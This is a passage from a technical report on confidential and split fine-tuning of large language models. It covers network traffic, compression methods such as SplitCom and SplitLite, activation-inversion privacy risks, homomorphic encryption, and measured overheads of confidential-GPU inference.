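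Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, measured how latency affects GPU use when messages are smaller. They split models across machines, with one layer on each, connected the machines at 500 Mbit/s and sent 512 tokens at a time. For a model of width 4,096, each GPU was busy 32.1% of the time with no added latency and 14.9% with a 100-millisecond round trip. For width 12,288, the share fell from 82.1% to 60.2%. These losses are much larger than two minutes in a job of an hour and a half, because a step of 8,192 tokens spreads each wait over sixteen times as many tokens.

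Long distances can also reduce the usable bandwidth. To use a line's full speed, a sender has to keep sending data while it waits for the receiver to confirm earlier data. On a 1 Gbit/s line with a 50-millisecond round trip, this means having about 6 MB sent but not yet confirmed. A badly configured connection may allow less than that and never reach the line's full speed, so it helps to test the real transfer speed between the two sides before estimating how long a job will take.

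Many connections also upload more slowly than they download. Li and colleagues cite average 5G speeds of 30.6 Mbit/s up and 166.8 Mbit/s down. The customer uploads crossings 1 and 3 and downloads crossings 2 and 4. At these speeds, the ten-million-token job takes about 24 hours of uploading and 4 hours of downloading. Freezing the first layers would save only about 2 of those 28 hours, because the crossing it removes is a download. On a symmetric fibre line, freezing them would save a quarter of the sending time.

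### Why larger models spend less of their time on the network

The traffic formula does not include the number of weights. Adding layers to a model increases the computation per token but not the traffic. Doubling the layer width H doubles the traffic and roughly quadruples the computation, because each token passes through matrices of roughly H × H numbers.

Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. In their test at 500 Mbit/s with no added latency, GPUs were busy 18.0% of the time for a model 768 numbers wide (the size of the original BERT), 32.1% at width 4,096 and 82.1% at width 12,288, because larger models required more computation between messages.

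The same pattern holds for split fine-tuning. The table assumes a 1 Gbit/s line, ten million tokens and four crossings. The computing time comes from NVIDIA's LoRA benchmark for Llama 3 70B, which works out to about 7,900 tokens per second on eight H100s. For the other models, the table scales that time by the number of weights each token uses. The table ignores memory limits and the time the customer's own layers take.

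| Model | Weights used per token | Hidden width | Sending | Computing | Network share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 44 min | 2 min | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 8,192 | 87 min | 21 min | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | 175 min | 123 min | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion (of about a trillion) | 7,168 | 76 min | 10 min | 89% |

Kimi K2 has over ten times as many weights as Llama 3 70B but sends less data per token, because it is narrower. Its network share is still higher, because it is a mixture of experts and does proportionally even less arithmetic per token. The square-cube law works well for ordinary dense models but poorly for mixtures of experts, which include many of the largest open models.

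The network's share of the time also stops falling if the owner uses more GPUs for a larger model, as owners generally do. If six times as many GPUs cut the computing for the 405-billion-weight model to about 20 minutes, the network would again take about 90% of the time. For a model of width 8,192, a 1 Gbit/s line carries about 1,900 tokens per second, which is about as many as two H100s can train on by NVIDIA's benchmark. At that line speed, the owner gains little by adding GPUs beyond those needed to hold the model.

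### Where to put the cuts

Liu and colleagues point out that moving the cut in a language model doesn't change the traffic, because every layer has the same width. In many image models, by contrast, the data shrink as they pass through the layers, so a later cut sends less. Moving the cut in a language model does change how much computing the customer does, how many of the owner's layers the customer receives, and how easily the owner can work out the text from the activations.

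The table shows the first two for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers of about 0.86 billion weights each. The embedding table and the output layer have about 1.05 billion weights each.

| What the customer runs | Weights the customer receives | Share of the model | Memory at two bytes per weight | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table and output layer only | 2.1 billion | 3% | 4 GB | 65.5 KB |
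| Those, plus the first 3 and last 3 layers | 7.2 billion | 10% | 14 GB | 65.5 KB |
| Those, plus the first 64 and last 3 layers | 59 billion | 84% | 119 GB | 65.5 KB |

An owner who wants to hide the weights will want one of the first two rows. The customer usually will too, because 14 GB fits on a good desktop GPU, while 119 GB does not fit on an H100.

*Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass, 2026) favours much deeper cuts. It considers a server that handles many customers one after another, so each layer moved to the customers relieves the bottleneck. If the two sides can work at the same time on different batches, the best share of layers for each customer is K/(K + s), where K is the number of customers and s is how many times faster the server is than one customer. This gives 91% for ten customers with machines as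 fast as the server, and 9%, or about seven of 80 layers, for one customer and a server ten times faster. If only one side can compute at a time, moving any layer to a slower customer makes the step longer.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that deep cuts made the trained models worse. Across three ways of merging the customers' adapters, the smallest GPT-2 had an average quality score of 0.56 to 0.62 with shallow cuts and 0.50 to 0.57 with deep ones. They attribute the drop mainly to merging errors, which the few remaining server layers don't correct. A job with one customer needs no merging, so it should not suffer from these errors.

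For a single customer, the argument for a deep cut is privacy. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that after layer 2 or 3 the activations still look almost exactly like token embeddings, so the text is trivial to recover. A cut at layer 30 of 32 makes recovery difficult but leaves the customer to do over 90% of the computing.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how this changes with depth by training a small network to guess the original tokens from the activations at each possible cut. On three sizes of GPT-2, the network recovered nearly all the tokens when the cut was within the first 40% of the layers. Recovery dropped sharply after about 80% and was close to zero after 90%. Llama 3 8B behaved similarly.

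Depth does not guarantee protection, because another attacker may do better than this network. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) recovered readable text from activations at the 20th layer. *What Does the Server See?* reports that layers also differ in how well they resist inversion, so the exact layer may matter as well as the depth.

Even a deep first cut would not protect the training text if only a few layers follow the second cut, because the owner also sees the activations v there. The owner can run v through its own copy of those last layers, C, to get the model's next-token predictions at every position. Fine-tuning changes C only slightly, so the original copy still works well even if the customer never sends back the trained one.

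The gradient in crossing 3 reveals more because it depends on the correct token. The owner can test candidate tokens on its copy of C and look for those that produce the same gradient. Liu and colleagues describe an attack, BiSR, that combines the gradients with the activations and recovers the text more accurately than using either alone.

The protection in these experiments can also depend on what else the customer sends. Ramesh and colleagues tested a setup that follows *SplitLoRA*, where the customer sends the labels to the owner. If the labels are the text itself, a deep cut hides very little from the owner.

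With a shallow cut, then, a customer should assume that the owner can read most of its training text if it tries. PrivPair is meant to prevent this. The customer adds two small networks that the owner never receives. The one after A alters the activations so that the owner's copy of C no longer decodes them, and the one before C mostly undoes the change. The middle layers have to stay frozen, because training them on altered activations would make them work badly on normal ones.

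The altered activations have the same width as the originals, so fine-tuning traffic stays at 65.5 KB per token. But the customer first has to train the two private networks on public text, and retrain them briefly as the model changes. Each public token goes through the owner's layers twice, once altered and once not, and the altered pass also needs gradients. That probably makes six crossings, or 98 KB per token for Llama 3 70B. A million public tokens would add about 13 minutes of transfer time at 1 Gbit/s.

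## Measured speed of split fine-tuning and ways to cut its traffic

Researchers built most of the split fine-tuning systems tested so far for phones, small devices and organisations that cannot hold a large model, rather than to hide weights. The systems usually had many customers training one shared model over a mobile network. The models below have at most three billion weights, and in most of the tests the network speed is simulated. The experiments are still useful for judging whether splitting a model makes the result worse and how far software can shrink the traffic.

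### Splitting without compression

SplitLoRA is the baseline for much of the later work. Lin and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium (124 million and 355 million weights) on E2E, a set of about 42,000 short restaurant descriptions written from lists of facts. Three customers each ran the first three layers. A server ran the rest and received the labels.

The split models were about as good as models trained in one place. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how closely generated text matches human-written text. With LoRA matrices of rank 8, GPT-2 Small scored 68.8 when split and 69.4 when trained in one place, and GPT-2 Medium scored 69.2 when split and 70.6 when not. At rank 1, the split GPT-2 Medium scored slightly higher, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Split Federated Learning for Large Language Models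 over Communication Networks*, found an even smaller gap on GPT-2 Small. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, differed by no more than about 0.001.

The speed results are much less useful. Lin and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA took 4.7 times as long as SplitLoRA on GPT-2 Small and 4.8 times as long on GPT-2 Medium. But the ordinary run used one customer's machine, modelled as a single RTX 3090 GPU, while the split run used three of those plus a server eight times as fast as one of them, for eleven times the computing power in total. The speedup comes from this extra computing power, so a customer who could rent equal hardware for local fine-tuning would not see it.

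Even with that advantage, a 4.7-fold speedup looks optimistic for the simulation's 600 Mbit/s link. A batch of eight 512-token examples takes about two trillion operations on GPT-2 Small, or 0.06 seconds at the 3090's rated speed. At two bytes per number, the batch's activations and gradients take 0.17 seconds to cross the network, or about 0.06 seconds per batch with three customers sending in parallel. The network alone therefore takes about as long as one card would need for the whole job at its rated speed. GPUs run well below their rated speed in practice, but the 3090 would have to run at about a fifth of it for the speedup to hold.

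### Skipping activations that have barely changed

A fine-tuning job often makes several passes over the same examples. LoRA changes the customer's layers only slightly between passes, so each example produces nearly the same activations each time. SplitCom avoids resending these activations.

The customer keeps a compact copy of the activations it last sent for each example. On the next pass it computes new activations a and compares them with the stored ones, ā, using cosine similarity:

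similarity = (a · ā) / (‖a‖ ‖ā‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the new activations and the stored copy point in exactly the same direction. If it is above a threshold such as 0.98, the customer sends nothing and the server trains on its own stored copy. Otherwise the customer sends the new activations, and both sides update their copies. With two cuts, the same check runs on all four crossings, each with its own threshold.

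The threshold can stay fixed or change during training. Li and colleagues tried a simple rule that switches between a strict and a loose threshold based on how well the model does on held-out text, and a small reinforcement-learning program that picks the threshold. Neither was consistently better, so the simple rule seems good enough for a one-off job.

In the two-cut form, the adaptive thresholds reduce total traffic by 77–80% on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and by 84–90% on GPT-2 Small. The table shows the results on E2E with the simple rule.

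| Two cuts, E2E data | Traffic | Training time | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, uncompressed | 100% | 100.5 hours | 69.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, SplitCom | 22.5% | 33.6 hours | 70.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, 8-bit numbers only | 11.5% | 24.9 hours | 71.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, uncompressed | 100% | 110.3 hours | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, SplitCom | 16.3% | 25.7 hours | 62.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, 8-bit numbers only | 7.2% | 11.9 hours | 45.0 |

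Li and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to the uncompressed version. That is fair for GPT-2 XL, which stayed within about two BLEU points on all three datasets, but GPT-2 Small clearly got worse. On WebNLG, where the model turns database entries into sentences, its score fell from 68.7 without compression to 52.8 at best.

The thresholds may explain part of the difference. For GPT-2 XL, the simple rule required a similarity of at least 0.925 before either side reused an old gradient. For GPT-2 Small, the threshold was as low as 0.77 on one of the crossings. As a result, much of the training used old gradients.

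On GPT-2 XL, rounding every number to eight bits, without reusing old activations, cut traffic further than SplitCom, to 11.5% of the original, and gave a slightly higher BLEU score. Eight-bit numbers would normally take a half or a quarter of the original space, so the extra saving probably comes from numbers that round to zero and need not be sent. GPT-2 Small also did badly with this method, and four-bit activations made training collapse even on GPT-2 XL. Language models produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, and a coarse scale wide enough to include them leaves very few steps for the others.

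The one-cut tests suggest an even simpler method. Over ten passes on GPT-2 XL, a fixed threshold cut upload traffic to 10.0% of the uncompressed amount on each of the three datasets. The first pass is always sent in full and makes up a tenth of the total, so the customers apparently sent each example's activations only once. This has nearly the same effect as freezing the customer's layers. The fixed threshold lowered BLEU scores by 1.3 to 3.7 points. The simple adaptive rule resent at most the equivalent of one more full pass, and its scores were within half a point of the uncompressed scores or higher.

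Li and colleagues also tested newer Qwen 2.5 models on two sets of sentence pairs, again with one cut and ten passes. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the three-billion-weight version kept its accuracy (80.9% against 80.8%) with 10.0% of the uploads. The 1.5-billion-weight version fell from 78.3% to 74.5% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Old activations again seem to hurt smaller models more.

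### Sending only the difference

SplitLite sends data for every example on every pass, but very little after the first pass. In the first pass, the two sides exchange full activations and gradients and store them. After that, each side sends a compressed version of the difference between the new values and the stored ones.

The compression depends on LoRA. For an example of S tokens in a model of width E, the difference is a table of S × E numbers. LoRA changes the model only through matrices of low rank r, so most of the difference lies in a small number of directions. A standard technique called truncated singular value decomposition finds the k most important directions and writes the difference approximately as the product of two thin tables, one S × k and the other k × E:

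numbers sent = k × (S + E), instead of S × E

Li and colleagues measured how many directions hold 90% of the difference's energy (the sum of its squared values). With LoRA at rank r, activations needed fewer than r directions and gradients fewer than 2r. They used rank 16, so they set k to 16 for activations and 32 for gradients, then rounded the thin tables to four and eight bits.

SplitLite limits the buildup of compression errors over many passes by having both sides store the reconstructed version and compute the next difference from it. Anything lost in one pass becomes part of the next difference.

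| One cut, 30 passes | Total traffic left | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MNLI | 19.1% | 21.1 → 4.5 hours | 82.9 → 84.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RTE | 19.1% | 5.2 → 1.1 hours | 87.7 → 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MNLI | 11.4% | 14.4 → 2.6 hours | 83.2 → 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, RTE | 11.4% | 3.6 → 0.6 hours | 83.4 → 85.8% |

MNLI, like RTE, asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy never dropped noticeably, including on models with one billion weights. The apparent gains are hard to attribute to compression, because accuracy varied by up to a couple of points among the three runs behind each average.

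SplitLite cut traffic more than two older methods did in the same tests. AQ-SGD, which rounds the change in activations to four bits and the gradients to eight, left 39.6% of the traffic. Rand-Top-k, which keeps a random selection weighted towards the largest numbers, left about 40%.

SplitLite probably would not work with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in any direction, so there is no reason to expect a low-rank difference. SplitCom may also work less well, since the activations would change more between passes. Customers who need full fine-tuning would have to rely on eight-bit numbers, which don't need the activations to stay similar.

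### How much of this one customer would save

The savings above come from jobs with 10 to 50 passes over the data. Both SplitCom and SplitLite send the first pass in full, so unless that pass is also compressed, a job with E passes sends at least 1/E of its original traffic, and a job with one pass saves nothing. Fine-tuning a large model often takes only a few passes, which limits the savings.

The baseline traffic in these tests was also inflated. E2E descriptions are a sentence or two long, so most of the 512 tokens in each SplitCom example were probably padding. Because SplitCom measures cosine similarity over the whole example, padding could also have made consecutive passes look more similar than they were for the real text.

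The slow network is the other reason that compression saved so many hours. The server's stored copy of one pass of GPT-2 XL activations is 24.4 GB. Twenty passes with four crossings each move about 2 TB, which takes 85 to 90 hours of the 100-hour job at the average 5G speeds that Li and colleagues cite. On a 1 Gbit/s fibre line, the same transfer would take less than five hours. The SplitLite paper calculates its network times from those 5G speeds but takes its computing times from real devices.

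The next table applies the methods to the earlier 70-billion-weight example, with two cuts, four passes over 2.5 million tokens, and a 1 Gbit/s line. The SplitCom figures assume that each pass after the first needs 18% of full traffic, as the GPT-2 XL result implies. The SplitLite figures use the formula above with 512-token examples and extend the method to two cuts, which Li and colleagues did not test.

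| Method | Data sent | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| No compression, two bytes per number | 655 GB | 87 min |
| Eight-bit numbers | 328 GB | 44 min |
| First layers frozen, their activations sent once | 369 GB | 49 min |
| First layers frozen, and eight-bit numbers | 184 GB | 25 min |
| SplitCom | 254 GB | 34 min |
| SplitLite | 174 GB | 23 min |

SplitLite sends the least data, but freezing the first layers and using eight-bit numbers comes very close and is much simpler. That combination needs no similarity checks or low-rank calculations, and the owner stores only one set of activations. It should be the first option for a customer with a good connection. The main uncertainty is whether eight-bit activations are safe for a model with 70 billion weights. The improvement from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

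With longer examples, SplitLite's later passes send a smaller share of the full traffic. At 2,048 tokens per example and a width of 8,192, each would send under 1%, if the differences in a large model have as low a rank as in the small ones. The low-rank calculation also takes time, which was short compared with a slow 5G upload in the tests above but would matter more on a fast connection.

None of these experiments measured split fine-tuning over a long-distance internet connection. Petals ran large open models over the public internet in 2023, but its speeds depended on volunteers' GPUs, which a model owner would not use. The 500 Mbit/s tests by Ryabinin and colleagues, described in the previous section, are a closer guide for an ordinary business line, even though they involved training models from scratch across many machines.

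### Tuning the cut and the radio link

Zhao and colleagues tried to speed up split fine-tuning by adjusting the setup rather than the data. They simulated five small devices sharing a narrow radio band. Their method chooses the radio channels, transmission power, cut layer and LoRA rank together, and it took up to 60% less time than random choices. The radio settings don't apply to a firm with a fibre connection.

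Zhao and colleagues' finding that higher LoRA ranks reached a given error in fewer steps, up to a point, does carry over. With a single customer, the rank doesn't affect uncompressed traffic per step, so fewer steps mean less traffic overall. A customer whose job spends most of its time on the network can therefore reasonably use a higher rank than one fine-tuning locally. With SplitLite, a higher rank would also make the differences larger, which would cancel some of the gain.

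*Energy-Efficient Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models in Edge Networks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines where to split Llama 3.2 1B between device and server when five devices of different speeds share the server. The best choice was always for a device to run either all of the transformer layers or none of them. Every layer takes the same amount of work, so if moving the cut by one layer helps, moving it further helps too. Keeping the weights hidden rules out giving the customer every layer, which leaves the option where the customer runs none. The simulation assumes that activations and gradients shrink to a tenth of their size, but does not test how this would affect the model.

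Much other research covers customers with unequal machines, who may need to split the model at different layers and use different LoRA ranks. This problem doesn't arise with a single customer. When some customers ran two layers and others three, SplitLite's traffic savings stayed the same and accuracy changed by −2.1 to +4.4 points.

### Noise and encryption

Compression does not hide the customer's text, because the owner reconstructs nearly the same activations. A customer who wants more privacy can add random noise to the activations before sending them. The noise does not change the amount of traffic, but it lowers the model's quality. As the first section mentioned, adding noise is not enough protection by itself.

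Noise could also undo the traffic savings. If the customer adds fresh noise on every pass, an example's activations no longer match the stored copy, and SplitCom has to send them again. SplitLite would lose even more of its savings, because the difference between two sets of random noise does not have low rank. Reusing each example's noise on every pass would avoid both problems and stop the owner from averaging the noise away over several passes.

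Homomorphic encryption gives much stronger protection, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LoRA on Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers work at Zama, which develops this kind of encryption.

In Frery and colleagues' protocol, the customer keeps the LoRA matrices and the server keeps the original weights. To run a layer, the customer encrypts the input x and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by a weight matrix W and returns the encrypted result. The customer decrypts Wx, adds the LoRA part, performs steps that are hard under encryption, such as the softmax in attention, and encrypts the result for the next multiplication. Earlier systems divided the work in a similar way but, according to Frery and colleagues, sent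 the activations unencrypted.

Going by the protocol's parameters, encryption makes the data sent to the server 4.9 times as large and the data sent back 4.3 times as large. Total traffic grows by more than these ratios because data has to cross the network for every weight matrix, rather than only at two cuts.

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each needing four round trips in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One training step therefore takes 128 round trips, compared with two in ordinary split fine-tuning. At 50 milliseconds each, the 128 round trips add 6.4 seconds per step. The traffic is about 6.9 MB per token, counting all the encrypted inputs and outputs but not the final output layer. Sending the traffic for ten million tokens at 1 Gbit/s would take more than six days, not counting computation. Ordinary split fine-tuning with two cuts sends about 16 KB per token on the same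 model, roughly 400 times less.

Computation is also slower. On a laptop RTX 4060, the integer matrix multiplication that the encryption relies on reached about 800 billion operations per second, roughly a quarter of the speed of ordinary floating-point multiplication on the same chip. This comparison excludes encrypting, decrypting and repacking the results.

The more basic problem with using the protocol for hidden weights is that Frery and colleagues assume the base model is public. The protocol protects the customer's data very well but hardly protects the owner's weights. The customer knows every x that it sends and learns Wx in return, so it could work out W by solving a system of linear equations. The encryption leaves only about 12 reliable bits in each result, so the customer would need more than the minimum number of results, but a training job produces millions.

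### The owner's idle GPUs

In the 70-billion-weight example, a step of 8,192 tokens takes about one second of computing on the owner's eight H100s and 4.3 seconds of sending at 1 Gbit/s. With a single customer, the GPUs would be idle about 80% of the time. About five customers with similar connections could keep them busy. Eight-bit numbers halve the sending time, so one customer would keep the GPUs busy about a third of the time and three customers would be enough.

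When a server handles several customers, the model takes the most memory, at 140 GB, but customers can share one copy, as in the Menos system described earlier. Five separate copies would need 700 GB, more than the 640 GB that eight H100s have. Each customer also needs its own LoRA matrices and optimizer state, which together take perhaps a gigabyte or two.

The owner must also keep each customer's intermediate activations between the forward and backward passes. This normally lasts a fraction of a second, but in split fine-tuning it lasts more than two seconds, while the activations travel to the customer and the gradient comes back. Storing only the input to each of the 80 layers and recomputing the rest later takes about 10.7 GB per customer (80 layers × 16,384 bytes × 8,192 tokens). Five customers would need about 54 GB, which fits easily. Storing everything would avoid the recomputation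 but take several times as much memory. SplitCom's server handles customers one at a time to limit this memory use, so a slow customer can hold up the others.

*SplitLLM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading the owner's part of the model over two levels of server. It reports up to 74% less peak memory in simulations of 20 users with small text and image models. That figure compares a user who runs part of the model with one who runs all of it, so any form of split training would achieve it. On the language model, the central server's memory use fell from 3.96 GB to 2.25 GB, but each intermediate server needed the remaining 1.71 GB, so the design moves the owner's memory use to other machines without reducing it.

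SplitCom and SplitLite need additional storage because the owner has to keep activations for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL with two cuts, SplitCom's server stored 52.7 GB and each customer 5.3 GB. For the 70-billion-weight model and 2.5 million tokens, a two-cut version of SplitLite would store about 164 GB on each side at two bytes per number. The activations can go in main memory or on a fast disk, since each step needs only a small part of them. But the storage grows with the dataset, and the owner would hold a lasting record from which it could recover much of the customer's text, so a customer should ask when the owner will delete it.

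If no other customers can fill the gaps, the owner can save energy by running the GPUs more slowly. In the energy model that Li, Wu and colleagues use, the energy for a fixed amount of computing grows with the square of the GPU's clock speed. Halving the clock speed in the example would cut the computing energy to about a quarter and lengthen each step by only about 20%, because most of the step is spent on the network. Real savings would be smaller, since the model leaves out the power that GPUs draw while idle.

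## Running the tuned model afterwards

A customer who fine-tunes a model without receiving its weights also has to use it without receiving them. A LoRA adapter doesn't work without the original weights, and after full fine-tuning the owner will want to keep the new weights hidden too. Every later request therefore has to go through the enclave or across the split, which adds overhead each time.

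Running a trained model for users is called serving, or inference. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates its answer one token at a time, with another pass through all its layers for each token. Each of these later passes produces only one token per request, so a fixed delay per pass matters much more than in training.

### Measurements on confidential GPUs

In early tests on Hopper GPUs, reported in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) sent chat prompts to three models and found a speed loss below 7% for most requests. Several of them work at Phala, which sells confidential computing. Their largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had no measurable loss on an H100, but it wrote only 2.5 tokens per second even without protection. The 8-billion-weight model was about a ninth of the size but over 50 times as fast, so the 70B setup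 was probably very inefficient, and a fixed overhead is hard to detect when the baseline is slow. Large models do seem to lose less, though. Verma and Drean found a loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B on one H200.

Two 2025 studies also found low overheads. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a 4–8% performance loss on an H100, which shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs. *Mind the Trust Gap*, from Stanford's Hazy Research lab, reports just under 1% added latency for a 32-billion-weight model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

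The 2026 measurements range much more widely. They include a second Phala study, by Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*.

| Source | GPU and model | Conditions | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama 3.1 8B | One request at a time | 6.9% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | More requests than the server could handle | 15% and 17% |
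| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen 2.5 72B | Patched software, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3 8B | Unpatched software, 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5 397B | Patched software, 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 | Unpatched software, 1–32 requests | 48% down to 30% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, several models | Unpatched software, light to full load | 1–28% |

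NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed for confidential GPUs, but 12 of the 14 test points in its table lost more than 2%, and the average loss was about 4%. Verma and Drean report added time per token, which ranged from about 1% with software tuned by NVIDIA to over 100% for a single request on untuned software.

The H100 study in the second row, which Mozilla researchers published in July 2026, reports 21% added latency for Mistral 7B and 27–30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Most of that latency is queueing. The researchers sent Mistral ten requests per second, but their throughput figures imply that the server finished only about 1.5 per second, so the average request waited more than four and a half minutes for its first token. Once a reply had started, it took about 15% longer in confidential mode with either model. The paper also calculates speed losses as a percentage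 of the confidential-mode speed instead of the normal speed, so it reports losses of 15% and 17% as 17.7% and 21.1%.

### Waiting for each token

The largest avoidable loss comes from copying the new tokens from the GPU back to the processor after each step, although this copy is very small. A program on the processor, called the scheduler, prepares the next step. As with other copies in confidential mode, the scheduler has to wait for this one to finish before it can continue, so the GPU runs out of work.

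Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with Qwen3 8B on one B200. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. They then moved the copy to a separate thread so that the scheduler didn't have to wait for it. With this and related patches, a 72-billion-weight model ran within 1% of its unprotected speed at every load they tried. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA's TRT-LLM and a patched version of SGLang already work this way, but standard vLLM does not.

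Yin and Wang found that a simpler fix for vLLM is to turn off the overlap between one step's copy and the next step's preparation. They tested it on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model with 128 requests.

| Tokens per second on one B300 | Unprotected | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| Overlap off | 4,153 | 4,104 |

The overlap makes an unprotected GPU 9% faster and a protected one 14% slower. Turning it off on the protected GPU recovers 57% of the lost speed, and almost all of the remaining difference is the normal slowdown from running without overlap.

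Yin and Wang also wrote a 30-line patch that moves the copy to another thread. In their test with 512 requests, the speeds were 5,026 tokens per second in confidential mode, 5,518 with the patch and 6,020 without protection, so the patch closed about half of the gap. They credit it with closing up to 92%, but that figure is the patched speed as a share of the unprotected speed. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test.

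A customer who can't see the weights can't apply these fixes alone. Attestation checks the serving program, so the owner has to approve the patched version or changed setting before the key broker releases the key. The customer and owner should ideally settle this before training starts.

### Requests, reply length and number of GPUs

Serving more requests at once spreads the fixed delays over more tokens. When Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, confidential mode added 118% to the time per token for a single request with a short prompt. With 32 requests and long prompts, it added 49%.

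With well-patched software, the overhead can instead grow with the number of requests. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture of experts with 229 billion weights, on eight B200s. They measured no loss with one to eight requests and a 5.4% loss with 64 or more. The patches had removed most of the fixed delay, so the remaining overhead came mainly from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which takes up a larger share of each step as the batch grows.

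A server also reaches capacity at a lower load in confidential mode. In the Mozilla tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its top speed with 32 requests in progress in confidential mode and about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The researchers suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100 as a starting point.

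Longer replies reduce the loss when several GPUs share a model. Reading a prompt requires large encrypted exchanges between the GPUs, and a long reply spreads that overhead over more tokens. With 1,024-token prompts on MiniMax-M2.7, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token replies to 1.1% for 2,048-token replies. A law firm drafting contracts would lose less than a bank that sends long complaints to be sorted into one-word categories. The bank would do better with a model that fits on one GPU, because reading a long prompt there is mostly computation. On a single B300, Verma and Drean found that the loss for Gemma 4 31B was 22% with short prompts and replies and 11% with long ones.

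Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model also reduces the slowdown. With a single request, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its speed when split across four GPUs and 46% across eight. For MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so two four-GPU copies should serve nearly twice as many users as one eight-GPU copy.

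The relative loss is larger on faster hardware, because computing takes less time while the delays stay about the same. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. This is one reason the losses measured on Hopper in 2024 look so small. Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens and checks them together, also increases the overhead because it needs more exchanges with the processor. Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the overhead on one Blackwell GPU, to about 70%.

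### Models that overflow the GPU

Confidential mode slows serving most when the weights don't fit in GPU memory. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an 80 GB H100, so the software had to keep copying weights from main memory. Confidential mode cut throughput by 82.8% to 88.2%. PipeLLM, which encrypts the weights in advance, brought the loss below 19.6%.

A model that fits in GPU memory can still run out of memory under load. For each request, the GPU stores intermediate results (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. When many requests arrive, vLLM moves some of this data to main memory. For OPT-30B, this copying reduced performance by 33% to 53% in confidential mode, or by 5% to 14% with PipeLLM. Lower request limits or a GPU with more memory would avoid most of the copying.

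Customers with several tuned models face a similar problem if the models take turns on one GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, three models shared an H100, and the server met a 40-second deadline for about 50% of requests in confidential mode and 70% without it. LoRA avoids most of this problem because several adapters can share one copy of the original weights.

Restarts can be slow too. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto a B300 with vLLM's default loader, but 8.4 seconds with their own loader once it was warmed up. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both runs used confidential mode, so the figure compares the two loaders and doesn't measure the overhead of confidential mode. Their loader copies through several CUDA contexts (separate sessions with the GPU) at once. Using several processes raised the copying speed from 11 to 34 GB/s in their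 tests, while extra threads did not speed up copying in Asad and Grunseid's.

A customer with light traffic could run the tuned model without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights inside enclaves on Intel CPUs, which reduced throughput by under 10% and increased latency by under 20%. However, CPUs are much slower than GPUs even without enclaves.

### One round trip per token

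In split fine-tuning, bandwidth takes most of the network time. When the tuned model writes text, latency does. The customer can't start on the next token until the current one has gone through the owner's layers and come back, so each token needs a full round trip:

tokens per second ≤ 1 ÷ round-trip time

Each generated token needs a round trip, so if that takes 50 milliseconds, one reply can't go faster than 20 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are. A training step needs two round trips, but spread over 8,192 tokens they add only 12 µs per token, about 4,000 times less than in generation. For Llama 3 70B, the data sent per token totals only 33 KB in both directions, which a 1 Gbit/s line carries in about a quarter of a millisecond.

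The limit applies to each reply separately, and an owner can work on a hundred replies at once. A customer processing documents overnight may therefore hardly notice the delay, but someone watching an answer appear will notice it.

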